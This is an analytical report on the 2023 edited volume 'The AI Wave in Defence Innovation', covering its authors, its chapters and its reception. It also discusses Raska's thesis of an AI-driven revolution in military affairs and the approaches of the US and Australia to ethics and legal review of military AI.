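# The AI Wave in Defence Innovation (2023): the Raska and Bitzinger volume on national military AI strategies

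## The book, its authors and its reception

*The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* is a 284-page collection of essays on how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and how states try to control their use of it. Its editors, Michael Raska and Richard A. Bitzinger, gave it the subtitle *Assessing Military Artificial Intelligence Strategies, Capabilities, and Trajectories*. Routledge published the book in April 2023 for readers in security studies, public policy and the social study of science and technology. It contains an introduction by the two editors and ten chapters by twelve authors. Three chapters are general and seven cover particular countries or regions.

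Raska and Bitzinger open the introduction by asking how selected modern armies fit AI into their modernisation plans, what strategic difference military uses of AI make, and which variables influence whether armed forces adopt the technology. A chapter on one country can answer much of this for that country, but finding out which variables matter requires comparing countries.

Most of the text is behind a paywall. The exception is Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland's chapter on Australia, which they have put online as a full draft.

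### Terms

*Military AI* means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. The term is much broader than "autonomous weapon system", which means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a 2020 commentary for RSIS, the Singapore institute where both editors worked, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, listed warfighting, command and control, logistics, maintenance "and more". Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia’s Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, the draft of their chapter, divide the uses into warfighting functions, such as applying force or understanding a situation, and enterprise functions, such as personnel and logistics. Different rules apply to each. The personnel department handles AI that helps manage workplace safety,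 while AI in a new weapon goes to the military lawyers. They use the Australian government's definition of AI as a collection of related technologies that can solve problems and perform tasks towards set objectives, in some cases without explicit human guidance. This defines AI by what it does and doesn't specify the method.

*Defence innovation* means using new technology, ideas and organisation to change military capability, which takes more than buying equipment. In *Caught Between*, an article for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, Raska (2026) finds that Western militaries still often equate technological modernisation with innovation. He sees a risk that they will use AI to speed up established methods of fighting without asking whether those methods still work.

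*AI governance* covers the laws, principles, procedures and institutions that control the development and use of AI. Devitt and Copeland describe it as having social, legal, ethical and technical layers, with the technical layer consisting of algorithms and data. Treaties, testing standards and a defence ministry's list of ethical principles all count as governance under this definition.

### RSIS and the two editors

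Both of the book's editors have run the Military Transformations Programme at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The programme dates from 2003 and studies how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. Its web page, *Military Transformations Programme*, lists its research priorities as military innovation, strategic competition between militaries, and governance and norms, and the book draws on all of them.

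Michael Raska was its coordinator when the book came out; Manoj Harjani has since taken over. According to his RSIS staff profile, *Michael Raska*, he earned his doctorate at the National University of Singapore and wrote an earlier book on military innovation in small states. He has also taught and done research for Singapore's defence ministry and all branches of its armed forces. Since 2024 he has sat on the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international body that works on rules for military AI.

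Richard Bitzinger belonged to an older generation of defence analysts. According to ORCA's *Richard Bitzinger*, a profile by an Indian research organisation, he was a senior fellow at RSIS from 2006 to 2021 and headed the programme from 2012 to 2018. He had previously worked at the RAND Corporation, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and the US Central Intelligence Agency, among other places. Much of his writing concerned Asia's arms industries. He died in October 2023, six months after the book appeared, according to the journal Defence Studies in its announcement of a special issue he was to have co-edited. Raska wrote *A tribute to Richard Bitzinger* (2025) for the same journal.

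### How the book came about

Raska made the argument behind the book's title in November 2020, in "The Sixth RMA Wave", published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. He argued that AI was driving a new revolution in military affairs (RMA), a change in technology, doctrine and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought. Bitzinger (2021) took this up in an RSIS commentary on 1 February 2021, writing that if Raska was right, "we might be finally getting the RMA we have been looking for".

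Around the same time, RSIS was running a series of short commentaries with the Military Transformations Programme. It included Lamberth's piece of 28 October 2020 on the ethical principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted that year. The series was probably called "AI governance in military affairs", the words that begin the page's address on the RSIS site. Simona Soare, then at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, contributed *European Defence and AI* on 24 March 2021. Two years later she wrote the book's chapter on Europe, and her *European Military AI* opens on the same subject, Europe's place in a race that the United States and China lead. Jean-Marc Rickli, co-author of the first chapter, also wrote for a series with the programme, although his *Neurotechnologies and Future Warfare* is about brain data and may have belonged to a different one.

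The series and the book share a host, a theme and at least one author, so the series was probably the book's starting point. RSIS has not said so in its notices, though, and the overlap is only partial. Lamberth, for example, did not write for the book; Zoe Stanley-Lockman wrote its chapter on the United States.

The draft by Devitt and Copeland, dated 21 November 2021 and marked "for peer review", is better evidence of how the plan developed. Its first page shows that the book already had Routledge as its publisher, but was titled *AI Governance for National Security and Defence: Assessing Military AI Strategic Perspectives* and had three editors, Raska, Stanley-Lockman and Bitzinger. By April 2023 the book had its present title, and Stanley-Lockman appeared only as a chapter author. Neither RSIS nor Routledge has given a reason for either change.

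The new title uses a phrase from Raska's earlier work. He had titled a 2022 chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies "The AI Wave in Military Affairs", and he wrote again of an AI-driven revolution in military affairs in *The Future of Digital Warfare* (2022), an RSIS commentary published that December. The new title drops the word "governance", but four of the ten chapter titles still contain it. RSIS's notice of 21 April, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), also retains part of the old subtitle, giving the book's aim as assessing "military AI strategic perspectives".

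The finished book came out seventeen months after the draft, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine between the two, in February 2022. The draft is therefore a good guide to what Devitt and Copeland thought in late 2021, but a less certain guide to the published chapter. The chapter's title also changed slightly, from "Security & Defence" to "Military and Defence".

The volume is easy to confuse with another of Raska's projects. RSIS announced in *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies* that he had won a $61,812 grant in 2021 for a book project called "AI in Asian Armies: Technologies for Next Major Wars". That project covered a selection of East Asian militaries, whereas most of the country chapters in the Routledge volume are about countries outside East Asia. RSIS drew no connection between the two, so they are best treated as separate.

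### The ten chapters

Routledge's page for the book lists positions only for the editors. The affiliations in the table come from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, the programme of a 2023 launch event, except Copeland's, which comes from the 2021 draft. A dash means that neither source gives an affiliation.

| Chapter | Author | Affiliation at the time | Subject |
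|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jean-Marc Rickli and Federico Mantellassi | Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Military uses of AI and their effects on international security |
| 2 | Tate Nurkin | – | AI, technological governance and national security risks after COVID-19 |
| 3 | Cansu Canca | – | Putting an AI ethics framework into practice in defence innovation |
| 4 | Simona R. Soare | International Institute for Strategic Studies | European military AI |
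| 5 | Zoe Stanley-Lockman | – | US governance of AI for national security |
| 6 | Qi Haotian | – | China's AI development |
| 7 | Vadim Kozyulin | – | Russia's national AI strategy |
| 8 | Samuel Bendett | Center for Naval Analyses, Russia Studies Program | Military AI in Russia |
| 9 | Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi | – | Japan and South Korea compared |
| 10 | Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland | University of Queensland | AI governance in Australian defence |

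Russia is the only country with two chapters, one on the national strategy and one on the armed forces. The United States, China and Australia have one each, and Japan and South Korea share one. Europe also has a single chapter, which is little space given that the European Union alone has 27 states with varying technical capacity, as Soare had pointed out in her commentary. RSIS's April 2023 notice omits Australia from its list of the powers the book covers, although the Australian chapter was already planned by 2021.

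Singapore, India and Israel have no chapter. The editors can hardly have lacked knowledge of Singapore and Israel, since Bitzinger had published an article on military-technological innovation in both countries in 2021 and Raska had been writing about the Israeli forces since 2012. Raska did write a chapter on AI in Singapore's defence, but it came out a year after this book in a different collection, *The Very Long Game*, which has 25 country studies. Israel's absence soon became conspicuous, as by April 2024 Raska was publishing commentary on the Israeli forces' use of AI.

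The choice of countries also limits what the book can show about middle powers, meaning states with substantial but not leading military and technological weight. Australia, Japan and South Korea are all treaty allies of the United States, so a pattern common to the three might come from either their size or the alliance. A chapter on India would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

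### Reception

Routledge prints three endorsements of the book. Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defence College calls it "a must-read volume" and singles out the country studies. Chung Min Lee, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, expects it to become the most important roadmap to how AI will shape the world's major militaries. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security is more measured and values the range of national perspectives. All three know the field well, but publishers solicit endorsements to sell books, so these are not independent reviews.

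RSIS and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy launched the book with a webinar on 12 June 2023. Raska, Bitzinger, Devitt, Bendett, Soare and Mantellassi spoke, and Rickli moderated. All seven had edited or written part of the book, and there was no outside discussant. Rickli and Mantellassi, who wrote the opening chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2023), both worked for the Geneva Centre. The programme included contributors who wrote on Russia, Europe and Australia, but not those who wrote on the United States, China, or Japan and South Korea.

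As of December 2026 there is no sign of a review of the volume in an academic journal. *The Very Long Game*, the nearest comparable collection, has had at least one, Hamilton and Hepworth's *Book Review* in the journal of the Australian Army Research Centre. Many edited volumes go unreviewed, so the absence of a review is weak evidence about quality. But it does mean that no specialist has publicly assessed the ten chapters against each other.

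The book has also received few citations. The fullest use of it so far is in Janick Bayer (2023), *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, written within months of the book's publication. Bayer wanted to explain how a state succeeds in developing and integrating military AI, with the United States as the test case. Bayer takes three background claims from the editors' introduction: technological innovation is closely linked to national power, AI is spreading between militaries differently from earlier technologies, and armed forces everywhere are now trying to integrate it.

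Bayer then counts the volume as a whole among the few works on how military AI innovation proceeds in different countries. Bayer criticises these works for treating each case separately, without analysis across cases, and for describing what states do without testing any theory of why some succeed. A bachelor's thesis carries limited authority, and the criticism covers other studies besides this book. It is also too sweeping in one respect, since Hinata-Yamaguchi's chapter sets out to compare two countries. Still, the lack of comparison is a real difficulty, because the editors asked which variables influence the adoption of AI, and seven chapters by different authors, each on its own country or region, do not answer that question unless someone compares them.

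## The claim that AI changes military innovation

Raska restated the argument of *The Sixth RMA Wave* (2020) in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The paper, which is free to read, explains why he thinks AI differs from the technologies that earlier strategists called revolutionary.

### Revolutions and waves

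A revolution in military affairs (RMA) must combine new technology, doctrine and organisation with a great increase in the fighting power of the forces that adopt them. Bitzinger (2022), in *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, takes this last requirement from the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich. Buying drones and using them for the same tasks as older scout planes would therefore not count as an RMA.

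According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), Soviet military writers counted three such revolutions in modern times, driven by mechanisation, nuclear weapons and, most recently, information technology. American strategists took up the idea of an information-technology revolution, and the 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove them right. Wirtz (2025) writes in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that precision-guided weapons disabled Iraq's command system, and satellite navigation let American armoured divisions cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard.

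Raska divides the history of this idea into five stages:

1. Soviet theorists work out the concept in the early 1980s.
2. American strategists adapt it in the early 1990s.
3. Enthusiasm for technology dominates the debate in the mid-to-late 1990s.
4. The Pentagon puts part of the idea into practice in the early 2000s, under the name "defense transformation".
5. From 2005, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan turn opinion against it.

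He adds a sixth, AI-driven wave, which emerged after the mid-2010s. The first five waves, which Bitzinger calls revolutions in military affairs, are stages in the history of one idea, and the fifth is a backlash against it. A sixth wave could therefore bring much talk and investment without any revolution on the battlefield.

Raska's claims vary in strength. In a passage that Bitzinger quotes from the 2020 article, Raska writes that the AI-driven RMA "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare". In the 2021 paper he writes only that "one could argue" that a new RMA has emerged. He also sets aside whether it will break with past warfare, and treats the main question as whether Chinese or Russian advances can cancel out American ones.

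### Three differences from earlier waves

Raska argues that AI-enabled innovation spreads much faster than earlier kinds because the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, Russia are competing over it. He writes that for the first time in decades, the United States faces a rival that could carry out an AI-enabled military revolution itself, and that new technology becomes more urgent as the American technical lead shrinks. Comparing the time from first use to wide adoption for AI and for, say, precision-guided weapons would test the claim about speed. Evidence that great powers adopt AI in response to each other would support the claim about cause. It would count against Raska if armed forces announced programmes but fielded little, or if they adopted AI quickly for some other reason, such as a war.

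Raska also thinks that, although earlier waves used some civilian technology, commercial firms now develop much of the important technology and armed forces adapt it. He concludes that advanced small states and middle powers, such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel, can build niche capabilities of their own. If he is right, we would expect to find armed forces using AI made for civilian customers and smaller states fielding systems that work. He would be wrong if military performance depended on specialised systems that only the big arms manufacturers can build. Bitzinger agreed about the importance of commercial technology but doubted that smaller states would benefit as Raska expects. He cited a 2006 estimate that commercial research spending worldwide was about ten times military research spending, yet he warned that the AI-driven RMA could become a "big boys' club" because many armed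 forces lack the research base to absorb the technology.

The remaining difference is that Raska expects algorithms to shape human decisions in war. He points to advanced armed forces that are experimenting with autonomous weapons. In his December 2022 commentary for RSIS, he drew the contrast more sharply, writing that cyber capabilities in earlier waves had augmented the use of force without altering it. By that standard, AI has only augmented commanders if they make the same decisions faster, but it has changed the human role if machines choose targets or officers act on recommendations they cannot check.

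Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish a revolution in military affairs (RMA). An RMA is a change in how wars are fought, and only the premise about people bears directly on fighting. The other two describe how military technology develops and spreads. The premises give much better support to the smaller claim in the book's title, which is about defence innovation.

### Enablers and constraints

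Raska uses air power to illustrate the promise of AI. Air forces want "combat clouds", software that pools data from many sensors into one live picture, identifies targets and assigns each to the aircraft, ship or ground unit best placed to strike it. Some have also tested algorithms as a "virtual backseater" that runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation to reduce the crew's workload.

He lists several constraints that could make this go wrong. Commanders have to trust the software, and he quotes the engineer Missy Cummings warning that similar promises have often ended in costly system failures. Enemies can feed an AI system false data so that it draws the wrong conclusion, a technique called adversarial machine learning. He thinks this could be even more disruptive than AI itself. The systems must also cope with unfamiliar tactics. The army, navy, air force and cyber forces each have their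 own networks for communications, intelligence and battle management, and a combat cloud works only if they all exchange data in real time.

The enablers are sustained funding, organisational expertise (which includes large military and commercial research bases) and institutional agility. Raska expects these to matter more than the technology itself. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, similarly argues that social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors will shape AI's effect on the military balance along with technical ones. Raska's enablers partly answer the question in the book's introduction about which variables influence adoption. But Raska doesn't weigh them against each other, and "agility" is so broad that a lack of it could explain almost any failure in hindsight.

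### The two general chapters

Rickli and Mantellassi open their chapter by calling AI "the defining technology of this generation" and noting that militaries have already begun to use it. They cite Raska on the debate over whether AI will lead to the next military revolution, so they present his thesis as disputed.

The volume has had one journal review, *Reshaping National Security and the Future of Warfare*, which appeared in *Insight Turkey* and also covered two other books. According to the review, the book distinguishes optimists, pragmatists and deniers. Optimists believe that AI will transform the nature of war, with decisions at machine speed and swarms of drones that fight without human intervention. Pragmatists expect gains in logistics, reconnaissance, planning and training, but think that strategy will still depend on human judgement. Deniers doubt that AI is reliable enough for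 combat, because its workings are opaque, suitable military data is scarce and enemies can deceive it. "Deniers" is an unfair name for people whose objections are technical and testable. The review cites pages 12 to 18 for these categories, which are probably in Rickli and Mantellassi's chapter. If so, the case against the volume's thesis appears near the start of the book.

The second chapter, by Tate Nurkin, turns from warfare to risk. Its title describes AI and technological governance as "catalysts for abounding national security risks" in the world after COVID-19. The title alone doesn't show which risks Nurkin means, or whether the problem is too little governance or bad governance by states.

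### The objections

Both editors knew that earlier predictions had turned out badly. In RSIS's *4IR* (2021), Bitzinger recalls that enthusiasts expected information technology to bring military superiority through information dominance, networked forces and long-range precision strike. Armed forces instead changed cautiously and gradually. Raska agrees that ambitions nearly always exceeded what technology, organisation and budgets could support, and that most of the effort went into fitting digital technology to existing weapons.

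AI might do better because commercial firms now pay for much of the research, which eases the shortage of technology and money, and because rivalry with China may loosen defence budgets further. Neither removes the organisational obstacle, and Raska himself puts organisation ahead of technology. Bitzinger replies that AI may have the promised effects eventually, but that they will probably take decades to appear. He may be right, but then the claim cannot be tested for a long time.

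Wirtz also draws on the British-American strategist Colin Gray, who predicted in 1996 that any advantage from the information-technology revolution would fade because enemies adapt, technology spreads and dependence on information creates new weaknesses. Gray expected the technology to spread especially quickly because so much of it was commercial. By the same reasoning, Raska's premise that AI has commercial origins is a reason to doubt that it will give anyone a lasting lead. Wirtz also regards drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists had identified in the 1970s. On that reading, AI belongs to the late stages of that revolution and is not a separate one.

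Other critics doubted the technology. Puranen and Kukkola contrast Raska with scholars who find "narrow" AI, meaning systems with limited abilities such as machine-learning algorithms, too "brittle" for most military roles. A brittle system handles cases like those in its training data but fails on unfamiliar ones, which are common in war. These scholars would use AI only to monitor streams of data and operate semi-autonomous drones under human supervision. Hunter and Bowen go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. They argue that command in war requires abduction, or finding the likeliest explanation of incomplete evidence, and conclude that more data and computing power will not overcome this limitation. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that dependence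 on AI makes human involvement in strategic judgement more important.

Part of this objection is now out of date. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn broad patterns and that users can adapt them to many tasks. These models routinely suggest explanations for problems that are new to them, so a flat claim that machine learning cannot do abduction is hard to defend in 2026. The worry about deception holds up better, because an enemy can study a system and design cases that it will get wrong. Either way, Raska's premise requires only that algorithms shape what human commanders decide, not that AI take command.

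### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion in 2028, which implies growth of about a third a year after 2023. The 2028 figure would still be less than 4% of the $1.07 trillion for the US military alone in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital from January to October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. That figure covers defence technology in general, not only AI.

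So Raska was right that investment would accelerate, though these figures don't show that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. He was only partly right that rivalry among great powers would be the cause. Bego sees competition with China behind American policy, but also names Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a much smaller neighbour, as a major factor in the renewed interest in defence technology.

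Raska's premise about commercial technology has held up best. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff access to models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI, all firms with large civilian businesses. Suppliers may object to how a military uses their products, a risk that Raska's 2021 paper does not discuss. Bego notes that such a dispute had put Anthropic's role in doubt by early 2026. She also cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform Western ones, which supports Raska's view that smaller states can find niches. Bitzinger's "big boys' club" still applies to the most advanced AI, however. According to *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security*, AI capabilities spread rapidly through commercial platforms and wartime experiments, but infrastructure and supply chains still constrain the development of the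 most advanced models.

The evidence from war is more mixed. Mishra and colleagues describe how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. This showed where Russian troops were and allowed precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to help find targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Software like this influences which targets officers consider, as Raska expected.

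Drones are weaker evidence of AI's effect on war than they seem. Wirtz cites a claim by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that drones accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. They also wrote that ten drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million tank. If so, war has changed a great deal, but much of the change comes from drones being cheap and numerous. Bego warns against overstating how autonomous the drones are. In Bego's account, AI mainly helps pilots to lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming, although the technology is developing rapidly. This is close to the supervised role that the sceptics accepted for AI.

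The United States has meanwhile begun to reorganise. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By October he wanted $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, which he hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said in June that without such money the department might give up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That trade,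 still only a threat in June, would be real evidence of a revolution because new weapons would be replacing older ones.

Doctrine is further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that American operations in 2026 had exposed slowness in buying new technology and "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training and doctrine. It also insisted on steady annual funding instead of one-off infusions. That is close to Raska's point about sustained funding and awkward for Hegseth's plan. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Doicariu (December 2025) still described a sixth revolution as a possibility. That description still fits, because doctrine lags in the richest armed forces and most other states are using AI to improve what they already do.

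## Ethics and law as part of military AI strategy

Raska identifies commanders' need to trust the software as one constraint on military AI. The chapters by Canca, Stanley-Lockman, and Devitt and Copeland are about rules that could give commanders reason to trust it.

### The moral high ground as an advantage

Stanley-Lockman asks in the subtitle of *US Governance of Artificial Intelligence for National Security* whether there is "competitive advantage from the moral high ground". The answer is yes only if ethical rules give a state something its rivals lack. Her earlier papers contain most of the premises needed to argue that they do.

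The most developed premise concerns allies. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), Stanley-Lockman warns that allies with different legal and ethical assumptions may give their forces different rules of engagement and be unable to operate together. If one country sends AI systems to a coalition and another sends troops, the second may also feel that it bears more of the risk to life. Agreement on ethics would prevent this, and it would mainly benefit the United States because, according to her *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), China and Russia often act alone. The reasoning is plausible, but she presents the breakdown of a coalition over AI ethics only as a possibility.

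She states her premise about industry in a project description for RSIS, where she calls military ethics "an important signal to programmers and engineers", whose criticism could otherwise cut armed forces off from advanced civilian technology.

She only partly argues for a third premise, that ethical rules make systems more reliable. She says that testing a system throughout its life helps operators trust it. In the *Toolbox* she suggests that allies use each other's test facilities for a fee, which American agreements with eleven countries already allowed. If a system behaves predictably in an unfamiliar facility, both its makers and the ally have more reason to rely on it. But a rival with no interest in ethics also wants weapons that work, and can test them just as thoroughly.

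The argument also depends on the gains outweighing the disadvantages. A state that checks every system may field its systems later than a rival would, and may rule out uses that the rival permits.

### The American principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months preparing them through public consultations, expert roundtables and a tabletop exercise. Stanley-Lockman gives the full text, which comes to this:

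- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
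- Governable: the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

These principles are hard to apply because they depend heavily on words like "appropriate", and the appropriate level of judgement differs between a maintenance schedule and an air strike. In her commentary for RSIS, Lamberth explains that the principles were deliberately vague because they had to cover every present and future use. Jack Shanahan, who had run the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for putting them into practice, said that nobody wanted to "put handcuffs on the department". Lamberth also cites a 2019 RAND report which found that the office could neither direct other parts of the department nor control their budgets.

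After comparing the United States with its allies, Stanley-Lockman also concluded that implementation would depend less on the principles than on the bodies overseeing them and whether those bodies could compel action or only recommend it.

The difficulty has outlasted the original office. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025) argue that defence organisations have moved from principles to guidance without a crucial step in between, and they focus on the trade-offs between values. A review of more than 1,000 publications, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026), found seven barriers to putting ethics into practice, including conceptual ambiguity and shortages of skills and money. The researchers think the barriers reinforce one another, so removing one shifts the pressure to the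 next.

### Canca's distinction

Canca's chapter, *AI Ethics and Governance in Defence Innovation*, is also about implementation. Her earlier article on AI in general, *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (Canca, 2020), offers a method for this. It separates core principles, which are valuable for their own sake, from instrumental ones. The core principles, which she takes from medical ethics, are respect for autonomy, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. Instrumental principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy matter only because they protect the core ones.

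The distinction is useful because instrumental principles can replace one another. In Canca's example of a system that helps judges set bail, explainability is crucial because the judge and defendant need to understand and challenge the result. In her example of a system that optimises a car's energy use, rigorous testing can replace explainability. Substitution doesn't help when two core principles conflict. Her example is a diagnostic system for a dangerous infectious disease. Asking every patient for consent to use their data would delay the system and lead to deaths, but skipping consent would violate patients' autonomy. She would refer such a case to an ethicist.

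By this test, most of the Pentagon's principles are instrumental, and only "equitable" names a core value, justice. The department could therefore accept less traceability in well-tested software that forecasts demand for spare parts, but not in software that recommends targets. This distinction is a more practical guide than the list alone.

Medical ethics is less useful for weapons. It starts from a duty not to harm the patient, whereas a weapon is meant to harm someone, so core principles normally conflict. Armed forces need rules about whom they may harm and how much, and those rules come mostly from the law of war.

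### Australia's reliance on existing law

Devitt and Copeland begin with law. They revised their draft after November 2021, and the later public version includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the time, Australia had neither a defence AI strategy nor an AI governance framework for its whole defence organisation. It had adopted eight voluntary ethics principles for civilian AI in 2019, but Devitt and Copeland point out that these give no military guidance.

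For weapons, Australia relied on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check for rules against the weapon itself, then compare its expected use with the rules on attacks, which require forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Devitt and Copeland conclude that users must be reasonably confident of how an autonomous weapon will behave before they deploy it.

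The review is part of what the Australian government calls a system of control. The system's nine stages begin with the legal framework and design, continue through testing, training and limits on use, and end with evaluation after an operation. The government relied on this system in 2019 when it argued that no specific ban on autonomous weapons was needed "at this time", if states upheld existing law. It had earlier called a sweeping ban premature.

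A committee of the Australian Senate had taken a different view in 2015. It was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons, thought that a separate arms control regime might be necessary, and recommended that Australia support international efforts to regulate them. The committee was asking for regulation and the government was mainly resisting a ban, so they disagreed less than it seems. But the committee had the better argument on one point. The government's position depends on other states upholding the law, and because Article 36 does not oblige them to publish their reviews, Australia has no way of knowing whether a rival has checked its own weapons.

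AI also makes the reviews harder. Stanley-Lockman explains that current methods validate a deep-learning system only for the conditions in which it was tested, and that a certificate may not cover behaviour the system learns later. A single review before purchase is therefore not enough. Australia's nine stages partly address this problem, provided that lessons from operations lead to a new review.

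### The Method for Ethical AI in Defence

Devitt and Copeland go beyond legal compliance by drawing on *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report published by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The report grew out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, other government agencies, universities, industry and civil society. It is not official policy. It sets out five "facets" of ethical AI, each with a question, instead of principles for the defence department to adopt.

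Three tools go with the facets. Developers use a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support and how people might misuse it. A risk matrix records each ethical risk, the action planned and the person responsible. For programmes above a certain risk level, the contractor must also write a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, which the department can use in its Article 36 review.

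Devitt is the first author of the Method, so the chapter's favourable account of it is not independent. Stanley-Lockman also praises it, as the clearest statement on ethical defence AI from any American ally in the Indo-Pacific, though she was then a co-editor of the planned book. She notes that it rests on a single workshop. Her best evidence that it can work is Athena AI, an Australian company that used it as a guide for software that identifies hospitals and other objects forces must not attack. The software warns the operator when a classification is less certain. This shows that a willing developer can use the Method, but is not evidence that the Method restrains developers who don't want to follow it.

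### An illustration: the Loyal Wingman

The chapter opens with the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed Australian military aircraft that flew a pre-programmed route under remote supervision on 27 February 2021. Devitt and Copeland do not apply the legal and ethical checks to it, so the application that follows is this report's illustration.

In an Article 36 review, reviewers would first ask whether the aircraft is a weapon, means or method of warfare. It hardly qualified as one on its 2021 flight. If the air force arms it, reviewers must check whether any treaty forbids such a weapon, and none bans autonomous aircraft as such. Its expected use is harder to assess. An aircraft that fires only at a target chosen by a human pilot raises much the same issues as a guided missile. If its software selects the target, reviewers need evidence that it can tell a military aircraft from a civilian one in bad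 weather, with damaged sensors and against an enemy trying to deceive it. They must also decide who judges whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

The five facets then raise further questions:

| Facet | Question in the Method | Applied to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Does the commander who sends it understand it well enough to answer for what it does? |
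| Governance | How is AI controlled? | When can the remote supervisor intervene, and what does the aircraft do if the radio link fails? |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Has it worked reliably in similar conditions, and do the pilots beside it know its limits? |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Which tasks do the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it to perform? |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Can investigators reconstruct what the sensors detected, what the software recommended and who approved it? |

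Responsibility is the most awkward of these. It would be unfair to hold a supervisor responsible for a mistake if they had two seconds to stop an attack. Devitt and Copeland borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. The facets help identify such problems early, but they don't specify how reliable the aircraft must be or how much time a supervisor needs.

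The case stopped being hypothetical in December 2025, when Boeing announced that its aircraft, now called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, had destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

### Building the checks into acquisition

Devitt and Copeland's main proposal is to add legal and ethical checks to Australia's process for buying military equipment. That process has four phases, separated by government decisions: strategy and concepts, risk mitigation and requirement setting, acquisition, and service and disposal. They want the defence department to tell industry its legal and ethical requirements before procurement starts, so that developers can remove risks during design. The contractor's plan, the five facets and the Article 36 review would then inform the decision to buy.

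The case for acting early is strong. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Emerging AI governance for international security*, connects it with a dilemma that the academic David Collingridge described. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody can foresee the need, and by the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. Checks at each phase give officials several chances to notice a problem while they can still fix it.

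But the proposal assumes that the defence department can influence the design. That is true of an aircraft built to order, but much less true of a general-purpose model that a company has already trained for millions of civilian customers. Devitt and Copeland themselves expect defence to depend increasingly on civilian research. The department can test such a model, restrict its use or decline to buy it, but it is too late to shape the design.

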